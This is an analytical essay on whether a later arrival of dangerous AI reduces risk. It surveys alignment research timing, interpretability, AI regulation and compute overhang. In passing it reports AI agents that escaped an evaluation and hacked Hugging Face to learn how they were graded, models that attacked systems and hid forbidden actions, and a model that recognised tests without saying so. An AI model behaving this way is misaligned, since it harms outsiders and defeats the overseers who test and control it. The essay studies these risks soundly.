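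They may also need a little time for technical work. Another commenter asked for a better argument that people can bootstrap alignment than a feeling that iterative design should work, and called this probably the biggest disagreement with the pair. Bootstrapping means using each generation of AI to help align the next. It requires enough time between generations to find out whether the last round worked, though not decades.

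Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, is harder to classify because he uses both kinds of argument. His main argument is about design. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the ones with the lowest cost. Part of the cost is built in, and training can't change it. If the designers assign a very high cost to harming people, the system should reject any plan that it expects to harm them, however clever it becomes. In August 2025 he restated the idea in a LinkedIn post, naming submission to humans and empathy as two of the guardrails to build in. This argument doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives. Its weak point is that someone has to define "harm" so that a very capable planner can't keep the cost low in a way nobody intended.

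LeCun cites slow progress when people call for safety work now. A 2015 discussion, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, reports that LeCun thought human-level AI was not near, that important issues would arise once it was near, and that until then people should talk about the risk but not act on it. In May 2024 he wrote on X that before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than humans, researchers needed at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat. He compared calls for such work to someone in 1925 calling for urgent work on the safety of transatlantic jets.

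LeCun's two arguments are connected. He believes that language models won't lead to human-level AI, and in talks in 2023 he also described them as impossible to control. He therefore expects the dangerous kind of AI to require a new design, which is the one with the guardrails. If language models, or systems built around them, reached human level in the next few years, his timeline would be wrong and he would lose his reason for expecting safe objectives. He resembles Clara in the earlier example, whose risk estimate rises if AI arrives early because of what she would learn from it about the world.

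Field's survey of 111 AI experts suggests that optimism like Belrose and Pope's is common. In the survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off AI that behaves badly. One cluster of respondents tended to see future AI as a tool without goals of its own, to trust that people could turn it off, and to consider catastrophic risks overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. On a five-point scale of agreement that people can always turn off badly behaved AI, those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who thought nobody should ever build it averaged 1.8. People counting on decades of preparation would hardly want AGI to come early. But only about 10% of those invited took part, and Field didn't ask respondents how a different arrival date would change their view of control.

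### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reject premise 2. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. This condition depends on what people know, so superintelligence built in 2070 would be just as deadly if nobody understood it any better by then.

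They do think that time could help. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky noted that getting from the first idea of AI to current systems had taken more than sixty years, and suggested that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could reasonably take at least half as long. A year earlier, in *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that if researchers had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He evidently thinks the problem has a solution that researchers might find with a century of good work.

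He doubts that ordinary effort would use the time well. For fifty years, a few hundred people might work on alignment while companies spend hundreds of times as much on making AI more powerful. Soares explained why that could fail in his reply to Belrose and Pope. He granted that researchers can probably work out what happens inside AI systems, and that this should eventually give them the understanding they need for alignment. But he argued that if the same understanding first shows people how to build stronger systems, the research brings the danger closer as well as the solution.

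MIRI also doubts premise 3. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), Bourgon told senators that they couldn't use the approach of the last fifty years because the coming general AI systems were different. Brooks, who expects society to adapt to AI one machine at a time, comes close to recommending that approach.

Extra decades would therefore lower Yudkowsky and Soares's risk estimate very little if the world used them as it has used the last two. They want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, which would also make it arrive late, but deliberately and with the time used differently. Their position in 2025 was essentially the one Yudkowsky set out in 2022 and 2023.

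### Russell's reply to "too far off"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that even if dangerous AI is far away, that is no reason to wait. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines that astronomers detect a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Governments would start work at once, because they couldn't know how long a solution would take. If dangerous AI is fifty years away and learning to control it takes forty, people can safely wait only ten years, and they don't know either number.

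Russell also answers Ng's Mars comparison by pointing out that nobody is trying to send billions of people to Mars, while companies are putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He thinks a better comparison would be a project to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people will breathe, drink or eat when they get there. He isn't hostile to AI, and in his *Written Statement* to the Senate, Russell (2023) gives its potential to benefit civilization as his motivation. Shorter timelines haven't changed what he asks for. In October 2025 he signed a public call that sets no end date but would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

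The skeptics' best answer is that an asteroid is a poor comparison, because astronomers know its composition and path. Nobody in 2015 knew what a dangerous AI would look like, and Ng complained that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. Brooks goes further: he thinks that when a technology is far enough beyond what people understand, they don't know its limits and end up treating it as magic. Nobody can refute a claim about what such a machine might do, and it's hard to see how anyone could test a safeguard against it. LeCun's example of 1925 is persuasive for the same reason. Engineers made jets safe by building, testing and sometimes crashing them, and a safety committee formed before anyone had built a jet engine would probably have studied the wrong things.

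This answer justifies waiting only while the machines' design is unknown, and it doesn't address how long the work will take after that. It also conflicts with premise 2, because someone who believes that early research is wasted can't also count those early years as preparation. If AI able to escape control arrives in 2080 and its design becomes clear only in 2070, then on this view only ten of the 65 years between 2015 and 2080 are useful preparation time.

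## Whether early alignment research helps with later systems

Premise 2 is that technical research done before the arrival date will work on the AI that arrives. To estimate how much preparation this research would provide by, say, 2080, a forecaster needs to know how many people will work on the problem each year and how much of what they learn will still apply then.

A simple model adds these up. If n(t) is the number of people working in year t, r(t) is the relevance of that year's work to the final system, and T is the arrival date, the preparation reached by T is

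P(T) = Σ n(t) × r(t), where the sum runs over all years t up to T.

Relevance runs from 0, for work that turns out to be useless, to 1, for work that applies fully. Staff numbers are multiples of the field's current size, so one unit of preparation is a year of fully relevant work by today's researchers.

Suppose today's field works for ten years on systems quite unlike the final one, at a relevance of 0.2. Multiplying years, relative staff size and relevance gives 10 × 1 × 0.2, or 2 units of preparation. A field with three times the staff that works for only two years, but on systems much like the final one, at a relevance of 0.8, accumulates 2 × 3 × 0.8, or 4.8 units. That is more than twice the preparation in a fifth of the time.

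Most real histories would have an early phase of the first kind and a late phase of the second. The table combines the two phases in three ways.

| | Early phase | Late phase | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI in ten years, long late phase** | 8 years | 2 years | 6.4 units |
| **AI in five years, long late phase** | 3 years | 2 years | 5.4 units |
| **AI in ten years, short late phase** | 9.5 years | 6 months | 3.1 units |

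Halving the ten-year wait removes 1 unit, while keeping the ten years but cutting the late phase to six months removes 3.3. In this example, the arrival date matters less than how long researchers have systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Brooks expects a long series of gradually worse-behaved machines, which amounts to predicting a long late phase.

Estimating the effect on risk requires converting units of preparation into a chance of success. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it, so each doubling adds about the same amount. If a doubling added ten percentage points, the chance of success would be about 2.5 points lower in the five-year history than in the first, and about 10 points lower in the history with the short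 late phase.

### Research that has to happen in order

The model treats ten people working for one year as equal to one person working for ten years. That is about right for some tasks. If a laboratory wants to try a million prompts on an AI system to see which ones make it misbehave, ten times the staff can finish in about a tenth of the time.

Other research has to happen in sequence. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish each story before starting the next. In alignment, a team might invent a training method, train a model with it, and watch the model in ordinary use for a year before learning what to fix in the next version. If a reliable method takes five such rounds, the field with two years and 4.8 units will complete only two, however many people it hires. The field with ten years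 and 2 units has time for all five, though it may lack the staff or the right systems to do them well.

Preparation needs enough total work and enough calendar time for the longest chain of dependent steps. A late arrival date is most valuable if that chain is long. Ord is less sure of the chain's length than of any other factor he discusses, but notes that examples from business suggest a couple of years at most. If alignment is similar, the chain would fit within five years, so having thirty would not help with this requirement. Yudkowsky's suggestion that the work could take thirty years or more makes sense only if the chain is much longer, or if people will spend most of the time on the wrong things.

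### When a year of work is worth most

Ord's main reason for delaying research is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so early researchers may study the wrong risk, choose the wrong approach, or spend a long time on work that later tools would make easy. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. At the time, the median expert in one survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so he was planning for a wait of 25 to 35 years.

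Ord thought that early work on choosing a direction, recruiting, or raising money could plausibly be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. An hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of labor in later decades, and the people recruited could work on whatever turned out to matter. One commenter replied that a movement needs something to build around, and that a field that only talks about doing research attracts people who like to talk about research. Ord partly agrees, since he allows for some early research that gives the subject academic credibility. In the model, the findings of such research add little, but the research increases the number of people working in later years.

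The field is still small, but it has grown. McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, which is broader than alignment. That is double his estimate of about 300 for 2022. He also estimated that about 500 people worked full-time on governance and other non-technical work in 2025.

If the field kept doubling every three years, an arrival date three years earlier would halve the total work done on the problem by then. On Cotton-Barratt's assumption that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, each halving lowers that chance by the same number of percentage points. Risk would therefore fall by the same amount for each year that arrival was delayed. McAleese's 2022 guess of one percentage point per year fits this pattern, and would mean that each doubling of total work reduces risk by three points. Once the field stopped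 growing, each further year of delay would reduce risk by less.

Cotton-Barratt agrees with much of Ord's argument but thinks that it neglects early arrivals. Many people will be able to work on AI that comes late, but only those already in the field can prepare for AI that comes soon. He compares a little extra work aimed at human-level AI arriving within twenty years with a little extra work aimed at its arriving in the fifty years after that. The ratio of their values is the product of three other ratios, for which he collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

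- how likely an early arrival is compared with a late one (median 0.22)
- how relevant today's work is to an early arrival compared with a late one (median 1.5)
- how much work the late problem will receive in total compared with the early one (median 10)

These factors multiply to make work on the early problem about 3.3 times as valuable as work on the late one. A second version of his model assumes that work done now attracts more work later, and it makes work on the late problem about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt concludes that the two are of similar value and weakly favors more work on early arrivals. He warns that another person's guesses could reverse the result. The Center on Long-Term Risk's later paper, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, also argues that funders should probably spend more now.

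The most useful of these numbers for premise 2 is 10. The median researcher expected AI that arrives late to have received ten times as much relevant work as AI that arrives early, or a little over three doublings. That would be a substantial preparation effect, but it is the median of only five guesses, which ranged from 1.4 times as much work (half a doubling) to 30 times (almost five doublings).

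### Leaving the work to the end, and to AI

The case for late work has become stronger since 2015, partly because researchers now have systems worth studying. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the 2023 calls for a pause were premature. As Ball (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, he wrote that the models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive anyone, and that studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, alignment research as recent as 2023 had close to no relevance to later systems, and most earlier work hardly counts as preparation.

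The other reason is that AI can do some of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Code isn't the same as research, but Anthropic also has an example closer to safety. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug-bounty program combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met the goal on October 6, almost three months early.

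That goal concerned misuse by people, and it was unusually well suited to automation because it is easy to check whether a jailbreak gets past a safeguard. Much alignment work can't be checked this easily. For example, nobody can safely test whether a model would behave well if it had a real chance to take over. AI may therefore add the most labor to the problems that are easiest to check, which aren't necessarily the ones that determine whether people keep control.

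Late work also has to fit into a short interval, which AI may shorten further. Suppose AI makes both alignment research and the development of stronger AI ten times faster. The two-year late phase in the example then lasts about ten weeks. The model still assigns this phase 4.8 units, but ten weeks is too short to observe a system in use for a year. Reviewers would also have only ten weeks to check what would once have been two years of research. Bostrom's schedule, in which safety research is fastest in the first weeks or months after AGI, has the same problem unless someone pauses development.

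The AI systems doing the research would be the same ones whose alignment is in doubt. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists AI safety research among the high-stakes settings in which an agent's mistakes could do the most harm. If an AI system produces a subtly flawed safety method, by accident or otherwise, and people rely on it, that work does more harm than good.

Early alignment research is usually expected to help with later systems through bootstrapping, in which a weaker system that people already trust checks the work of a stronger one. Checking is feasible partly because finding a flaw in a proposal is often easier than coming up with the proposal. Bootstrapping depends on the time between generations of AI systems, so someone who relies on it should worry less about AI arriving in 2030 instead of 2060 than about very fast progress shortly before it arrives.

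McAleese's count covers only humans, and outsiders can't yet see how much of this work AI is doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. If every large laboratory reported such figures, outsiders could estimate n(t) for the years when it matters most.

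### Anthropic's interpretability team

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, is a good test of premise 2 because it is one of the oldest and best-funded parts of alignment research. In principle, researchers who understood a network's inner workings could tell whether it had dangerous goals without relying on what it wrote. In April 2025 Amodei described the "tantalizing possibility" that the field could succeed before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

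In December 2026, the company's interpretability team announced that over the past year it had moved toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts produce behavior. The team kept some basic research on how models think and generalize.

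Lindsey's reasons are mostly about present needs. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people need other ways to see what a model is doing. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

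*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way of doing the translation. A model's activations are the long list of numbers that make up its internal state at any moment. The method uses two copies of the model. One learns to describe the activations in words, and the other learns to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model identified a situation as a test internally but not in its output.

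The episode suggests that years of earlier work had low but nonzero relevance. The team didn't reach its original goal, and the new method depends on a language model good enough to write the descriptions, which nobody had ten years ago. The older work still provided trained people and a way to check the new tool, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings partly with other interpretability techniques.

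Some of the older findings may also be wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several standard methods can produce plausible explanations even of untrained networks with random settings. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which the usual statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that he and others misread the original evidence, which he helped find in 2019, that networks cram unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Much of the field had accepted that view and trained second networks to separate the concepts. He now blames most of the mess in the image model they studied on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy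 to interpret. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, whereas his early audits of a newer model suggest that about 90% of the cases have one main function.

He calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, the field spent years building tools for a problem it had misdiagnosed, which makes that work even less relevant. But one of the people behind the original finding took seven years to reinterpret it, and a field with only two years would probably have relied on the mistake. This is some evidence that the chain of dependent steps can be longer than Ord's business examples suggest. The hypothesis would also mean that full understanding is more achievable than it seemed when Anthropic's team turned away from it.

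Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year before Anthropic. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems it could solve directly, using experiments to measure its progress. Neither team needed a precise forecast of AGI to make this choice, but when people expect AGI does affect which projects look worthwhile. A ten-year project is worth starting if dangerous AI is thirty years away, but nearly worthless if it is three years away. A shorter timeline therefore leaves fewer years to prepare and leads people to spend them working on today's systems. That work is highly relevant if the dangerous AI is a close descendant of those systems, but much less so if it has a different design or arrives in 2050.

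In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to know precisely when advanced AI will arrive, and that people working on AI risk should plan together for a wide range of dates. One team can reasonably focus on the next 18 months, but if every team does and AI arrives later, the field will have gained little from the extra time.

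## Whether laws and institutions use the time they are given

A good method for controlling AI achieves little if the companies building AI don't use it. The argument from preparation time therefore also depends on premise 3, that laws and institutions will adapt before AI can escape human control. These institutions include regulators, courts, professional bodies and the AI companies' own procedures.

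### The case from slow adoption

The strongest current defense of this premise is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025 for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It says little about when advanced AI will arrive. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, such as language models, from the building of products and from adoption, when people and organizations change how they work. They argue that methods can improve very quickly, but adoption can go only as fast as organizations can adapt, which took decades with earlier technologies. Electricity had little measurable effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned whole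 buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption further. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took over two decades because nobody could safely make each round much larger than the last. Regulators enforce some of these limits, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medical devices.

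If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions will have time to prepare even if AGI arrives early, because they can keep preparing during the years of slow adoption that follow. Their argument is meant to hold however fast AI methods improve. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

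They also consider superintelligence incoherent as people usually describe it, and they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Even if both claims about AI's ability are false, the claim about adoption could still be true. A laboratory might own a system that forecasts better than any person while courts and hospitals work much as before.

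But the claims aren't fully independent. According to a footnote in the guide, the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan (2026), in the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise defends the framework "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. A large enough advance in ability could therefore leave institutions less time than the framework implies.

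Adapting to use a technology is also different from adapting to control it. The factory owners who spent decades learning to use electricity were trying to raise output, and a hospital can reorganize itself around AI without anyone passing a safety law. Some institutions do neither. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernizing are plain. Narayanan and Kapoor mention such "sclerotic institutions" as an obstacle to adoption, but these institutions are equally a problem for premise 3.

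### Typical adopters and the fastest ones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expected in 2025 that AI would start improving itself within two to ten years, wrote *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Its main objection about adoption is that they focus on the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital that buys software for predicting sepsis holds meetings, signs a contract and trains its staff, but in one study the group cites, 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions.

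Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the guide that the reply "mostly talks past us" and declined to rebut it point by point. But they disputed this sort of statistic, because a doctor who has AI transcribe her notes counts as a user. In the American Medical Association's survey, about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

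Later figures support both sides. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that 57% of those used it in three functions or fewer. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans said they were using generative AI by May 2026. Both figures are consistent with AI use that is widespread but shallow.

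For AI that could escape human control, though, the typical firm matters less than the AI companies. The AI Futures Project lists AI companies, governments and militaries as the adopters that matter most. AI companies face little regulation, are unusually good at using AI, and can use each new model in their own research immediately, even if hospitals adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explicitly leaves out military AI.

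Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have since conceded part of this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which responds to a series of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the best known, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got onto the internet and hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan say they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test AI, before wide deployment, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

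This makes their optimism depend much more on premise 3, because it is now a view about what institutions will do. In the 2025 guide they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it didn't seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthrough, which would be as true in 2028 as in 2080. By September 2026 they were "cautiously optimistic" that control could keep pace with ability if companies and governments invested enough in it. They now want new research, usable tools and changes in how AI companies run themselves.

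### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for law's tendency to change more slowly than technology. A legislature has to notice a problem, agree on a text and set up an agency to enforce it, and by then the product may have changed. A later arrival date for AI would solve this if slowness were the only difficulty, because institutions would eventually catch up.

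One reason laws and institutions may not use the time they are given is that delay makes regulation harder later. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the United States has built up regulatory debt for decades by applying old laws to new technologies instead of writing suitable ones. The term is based on "technical debt", which programmers take on when they ship messy code and have to work around it later. AI companies now train models on data from social media and data brokers, rent cloud computing, and reach their users through search engines and app stores. Congress never properly regulated those markets, so anyone who regulates AI today starts with a concentrated and secretive industry.

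David Collingridge described a deeper problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this dilemma in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They grant that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late, but they argue that a democratic government can't legitimately impose burdensome restrictions, such as limits on publishing AI models, based on guesses that reasonable people reject.

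The dilemma means that legislators can use only the time between when people understand the danger and when it becomes too hard to act. Suppose AI able to escape control arrives in 2040, the danger becomes clear in 2035, and by 2038 too much of the economy depends on AI for anyone to halt it. Legislators have three years. If everything happens forty years later, they still have only three years, from 2075 to 2078, because the extra decades all come before anyone knows what to write into the law.

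Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend resilience, by which they mean taking steps now that will help society cope with developments nobody can predict. The AI Futures Project largely agrees with them here, and lists transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting among the policies they share. Such rules don't require anyone to know what the danger will look like, and they could lengthen the useful interval by making the danger clear sooner.

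The AI Futures Project said in its reply that none of the enacted bills it had listed dealt with catastrophic misalignment. In September 2025 California's governor signed a bill that comes close to doing so. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. He had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier.

### Drug safety in the United States

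The history of drug regulation gives premise 3 some support, although institutions acted mainly after people had died. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned mislabeled and adulterated medicines, but it let companies sell a new drug without testing whether it was safe. A stronger bill introduced in 1933 stalled in Congress. In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an elixir, which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. In June 1938, Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

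Much the same thing happened a generation later. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959, and his reform bill was in trouble by 1962. That summer Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had used the agency's powers under the 1938 law to keep it off the American market. By October Congress had passed a revised version of Kefauver's bill, which required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

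So institutions did adapt, and the first reform greatly reduced the harm from the next bad drug. But the 31 years from 1906 to 1937 produced less protection than the eight or nine months after the poisonings. Reformers did have a bill ready by the time the public wanted one, and that kind of preparation may be the most we can rely on a late AI arrival date to provide. Passing it also took a disaster that was limited in size and had an obvious cause. An AI takeover would have neither feature, so the pressure for reform would have to come from smaller failures beforehand.

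### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to legislate before a disaster. The table lists its main dates alongside what AI could do at the time.

| Date | Step | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| **April 21, 2021** | The European Commission proposes the Act. | GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs but often failed at simple arithmetic. |
| **August 1, 2024** | The Act enters into force. | Chatbots could pass professional exams but seldom finished software tasks that take a person an hour. |
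| **August 2, 2025** | Duties for general-purpose models begin. | Experimental models had just reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. |
| **August 2, 2026** | The Commission can enforce those duties. | Agents could break into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. |
| **December 2, 2027** | Postponed duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending. | Unknown |
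| **August 2, 2028** | Postponed duties begin for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. | Unknown |

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It classed software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, for example, but not spam filters. This made sense when each system did one job, but it left no obvious place for a model that can draft a poem, screen applicants and write computer code. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, and negotiators then wrote most of the present rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These are the parts of the Act most relevant to keeping control of AI and, as Collingridge would have predicted, the 2021 drafters hadn't thought to include them.

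Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers took effect on schedule, a little over five years after the law was proposed. At that pace, someone who expects dangerous AI in 2080 can expect time for about ten more laws, each correcting the last, while someone who expects it in 2030 has to rely mostly on this one.

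The EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to start on August 2, 2026 for most uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline, postponed them by 16 and 12 months respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, and businesses had lobbied for relief. These duties mostly concern fairness and safety in particular uses, so the delay is weak evidence about control of the most advanced systems. But it shows that a legislature can be unprepared for its own deadline even with two years' notice.

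The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, which is the stage about which Kapoor and Narayanan revised their views. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a law that regulates products may not cover the stage at which a developer first loses control.

### When a distant date discourages preparation

Expecting dangerous AI to arrive late can lead people to put off the preparation that was supposed to make a late arrival safe. Suppose legislators start serious work only when they think dangerous AI is ten years away. If they judge the date correctly, they will have ten years of preparation whether it arrives in 2040 or 2090, so the extra fifty years add none. If they expect it in 2090 and it arrives in 2050, they will not have started.

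A single forecaster can consistently say that the risk is low because other people will spend the coming decades on the problem. But if nearly everyone in a society reasons this way, few people will be left to do that work. The belief that AGI is too far off to worry about was common among the experts Field surveyed.

The AI Futures Project gives four examples of people wasting a long warning: climate change, the US federal debt, antibiotic resistance, and the housing shortage in big cities. It argues that acting decades ago would have been much cheaper in each case. But the group picked its examples with hindsight, and there are counterexamples. Programmers fixed most of the year-2000 computer bug in time, although they knew the exact deadline and how to fix the bug, and we know neither for AI.

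Readers can take Narayanan and Kapoor's argument as a case for doing nothing, though the two don't recommend that. A review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review new work, treats their essay *AI as Normal Technology* as a case against passing AI safety laws now, though not against laws on present harms such as deepfakes. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

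The usual reply is that foresight is unnecessary because frightening incidents will prompt action well before the worst systems exist. The events of 2026 support part of this. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that misbehaving agents drew wide publicity and a fierce public reaction while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. How long such warnings continue depends on how long AI systems stay bad at hiding their actions.

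But attention hasn't reliably turned into law. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts roughly one wave of alarm a year since an open letter in 2023 called for pausing large AI experiments. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, argues that the US government has moved the other way. It reversed the previous administration's executive order on AI and progress on testing, and it has renamed its AI testing center twice. In late November, the president threatened agency action to make "Super Intelligence" the technology's mandatory name. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves are unsure whether the reaction will change how companies behave, although Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

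Another reply is that companies will make AI controllable because customers won't buy it otherwise. Pressure from customers works best when the buyer suffers from the failure. A carmaker whose self-driving cars crash will lose sales, which is one reason the technology took so long. This pressure works less well for chatbots. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company briefly took it down, and the AI Futures Project notes that millions of people went straight back to asking it factual questions. Investors have been forgiving too. Kornbluh reports that Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify", and still went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

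Commercial pressure is weakest when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, which would give developers a financial reason to prevent such attacks. But they also think policymakers need to clarify that liability, so this incentive partly depends on legislators acting in time.

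## Whether waiting can add danger

Premise 4 is that waiting brings no new danger large enough to cancel the gain from preparation. Whether this holds depends partly on why the AI arrives late. The AI may be late because it is hard to build, as timeline skeptics expect, or because governments and companies hold it back. Most writing on the dangers of delay concerns deliberate pauses, and some of those dangers don't apply when the AI is late only because nobody knows how to build it.

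### Computing hardware piles up

Suppose dangerous AI requires an idea that nobody has had yet. If someone has it in 2030, trying it out might take most of a laboratory's chips, and each stronger version might have to wait for a new data center. If someone has it in 2060, chips will probably be far cheaper and more plentiful, and the laboratory might go from a weak first version to a very strong one in weeks. That would skip the long series of gradually worse-behaved machines that Brooks expects, and researchers would lose most of the time they could have spent studying systems like the dangerous one.

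This unused room for growth is called an overhang, which AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more computing power for training. It argues that limits on training lead to faster progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades them and progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been. Governments could therefore reduce the danger by lifting a limit slowly. An idea that arrives late is harder to manage because nobody chooses when it arrives.

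A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause if three new generations of chips appeared in that time, each four times as good as the last. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which a laboratory's computing power also grows 64-fold in three years, though that growth comes from buying more chips as well as better ones.

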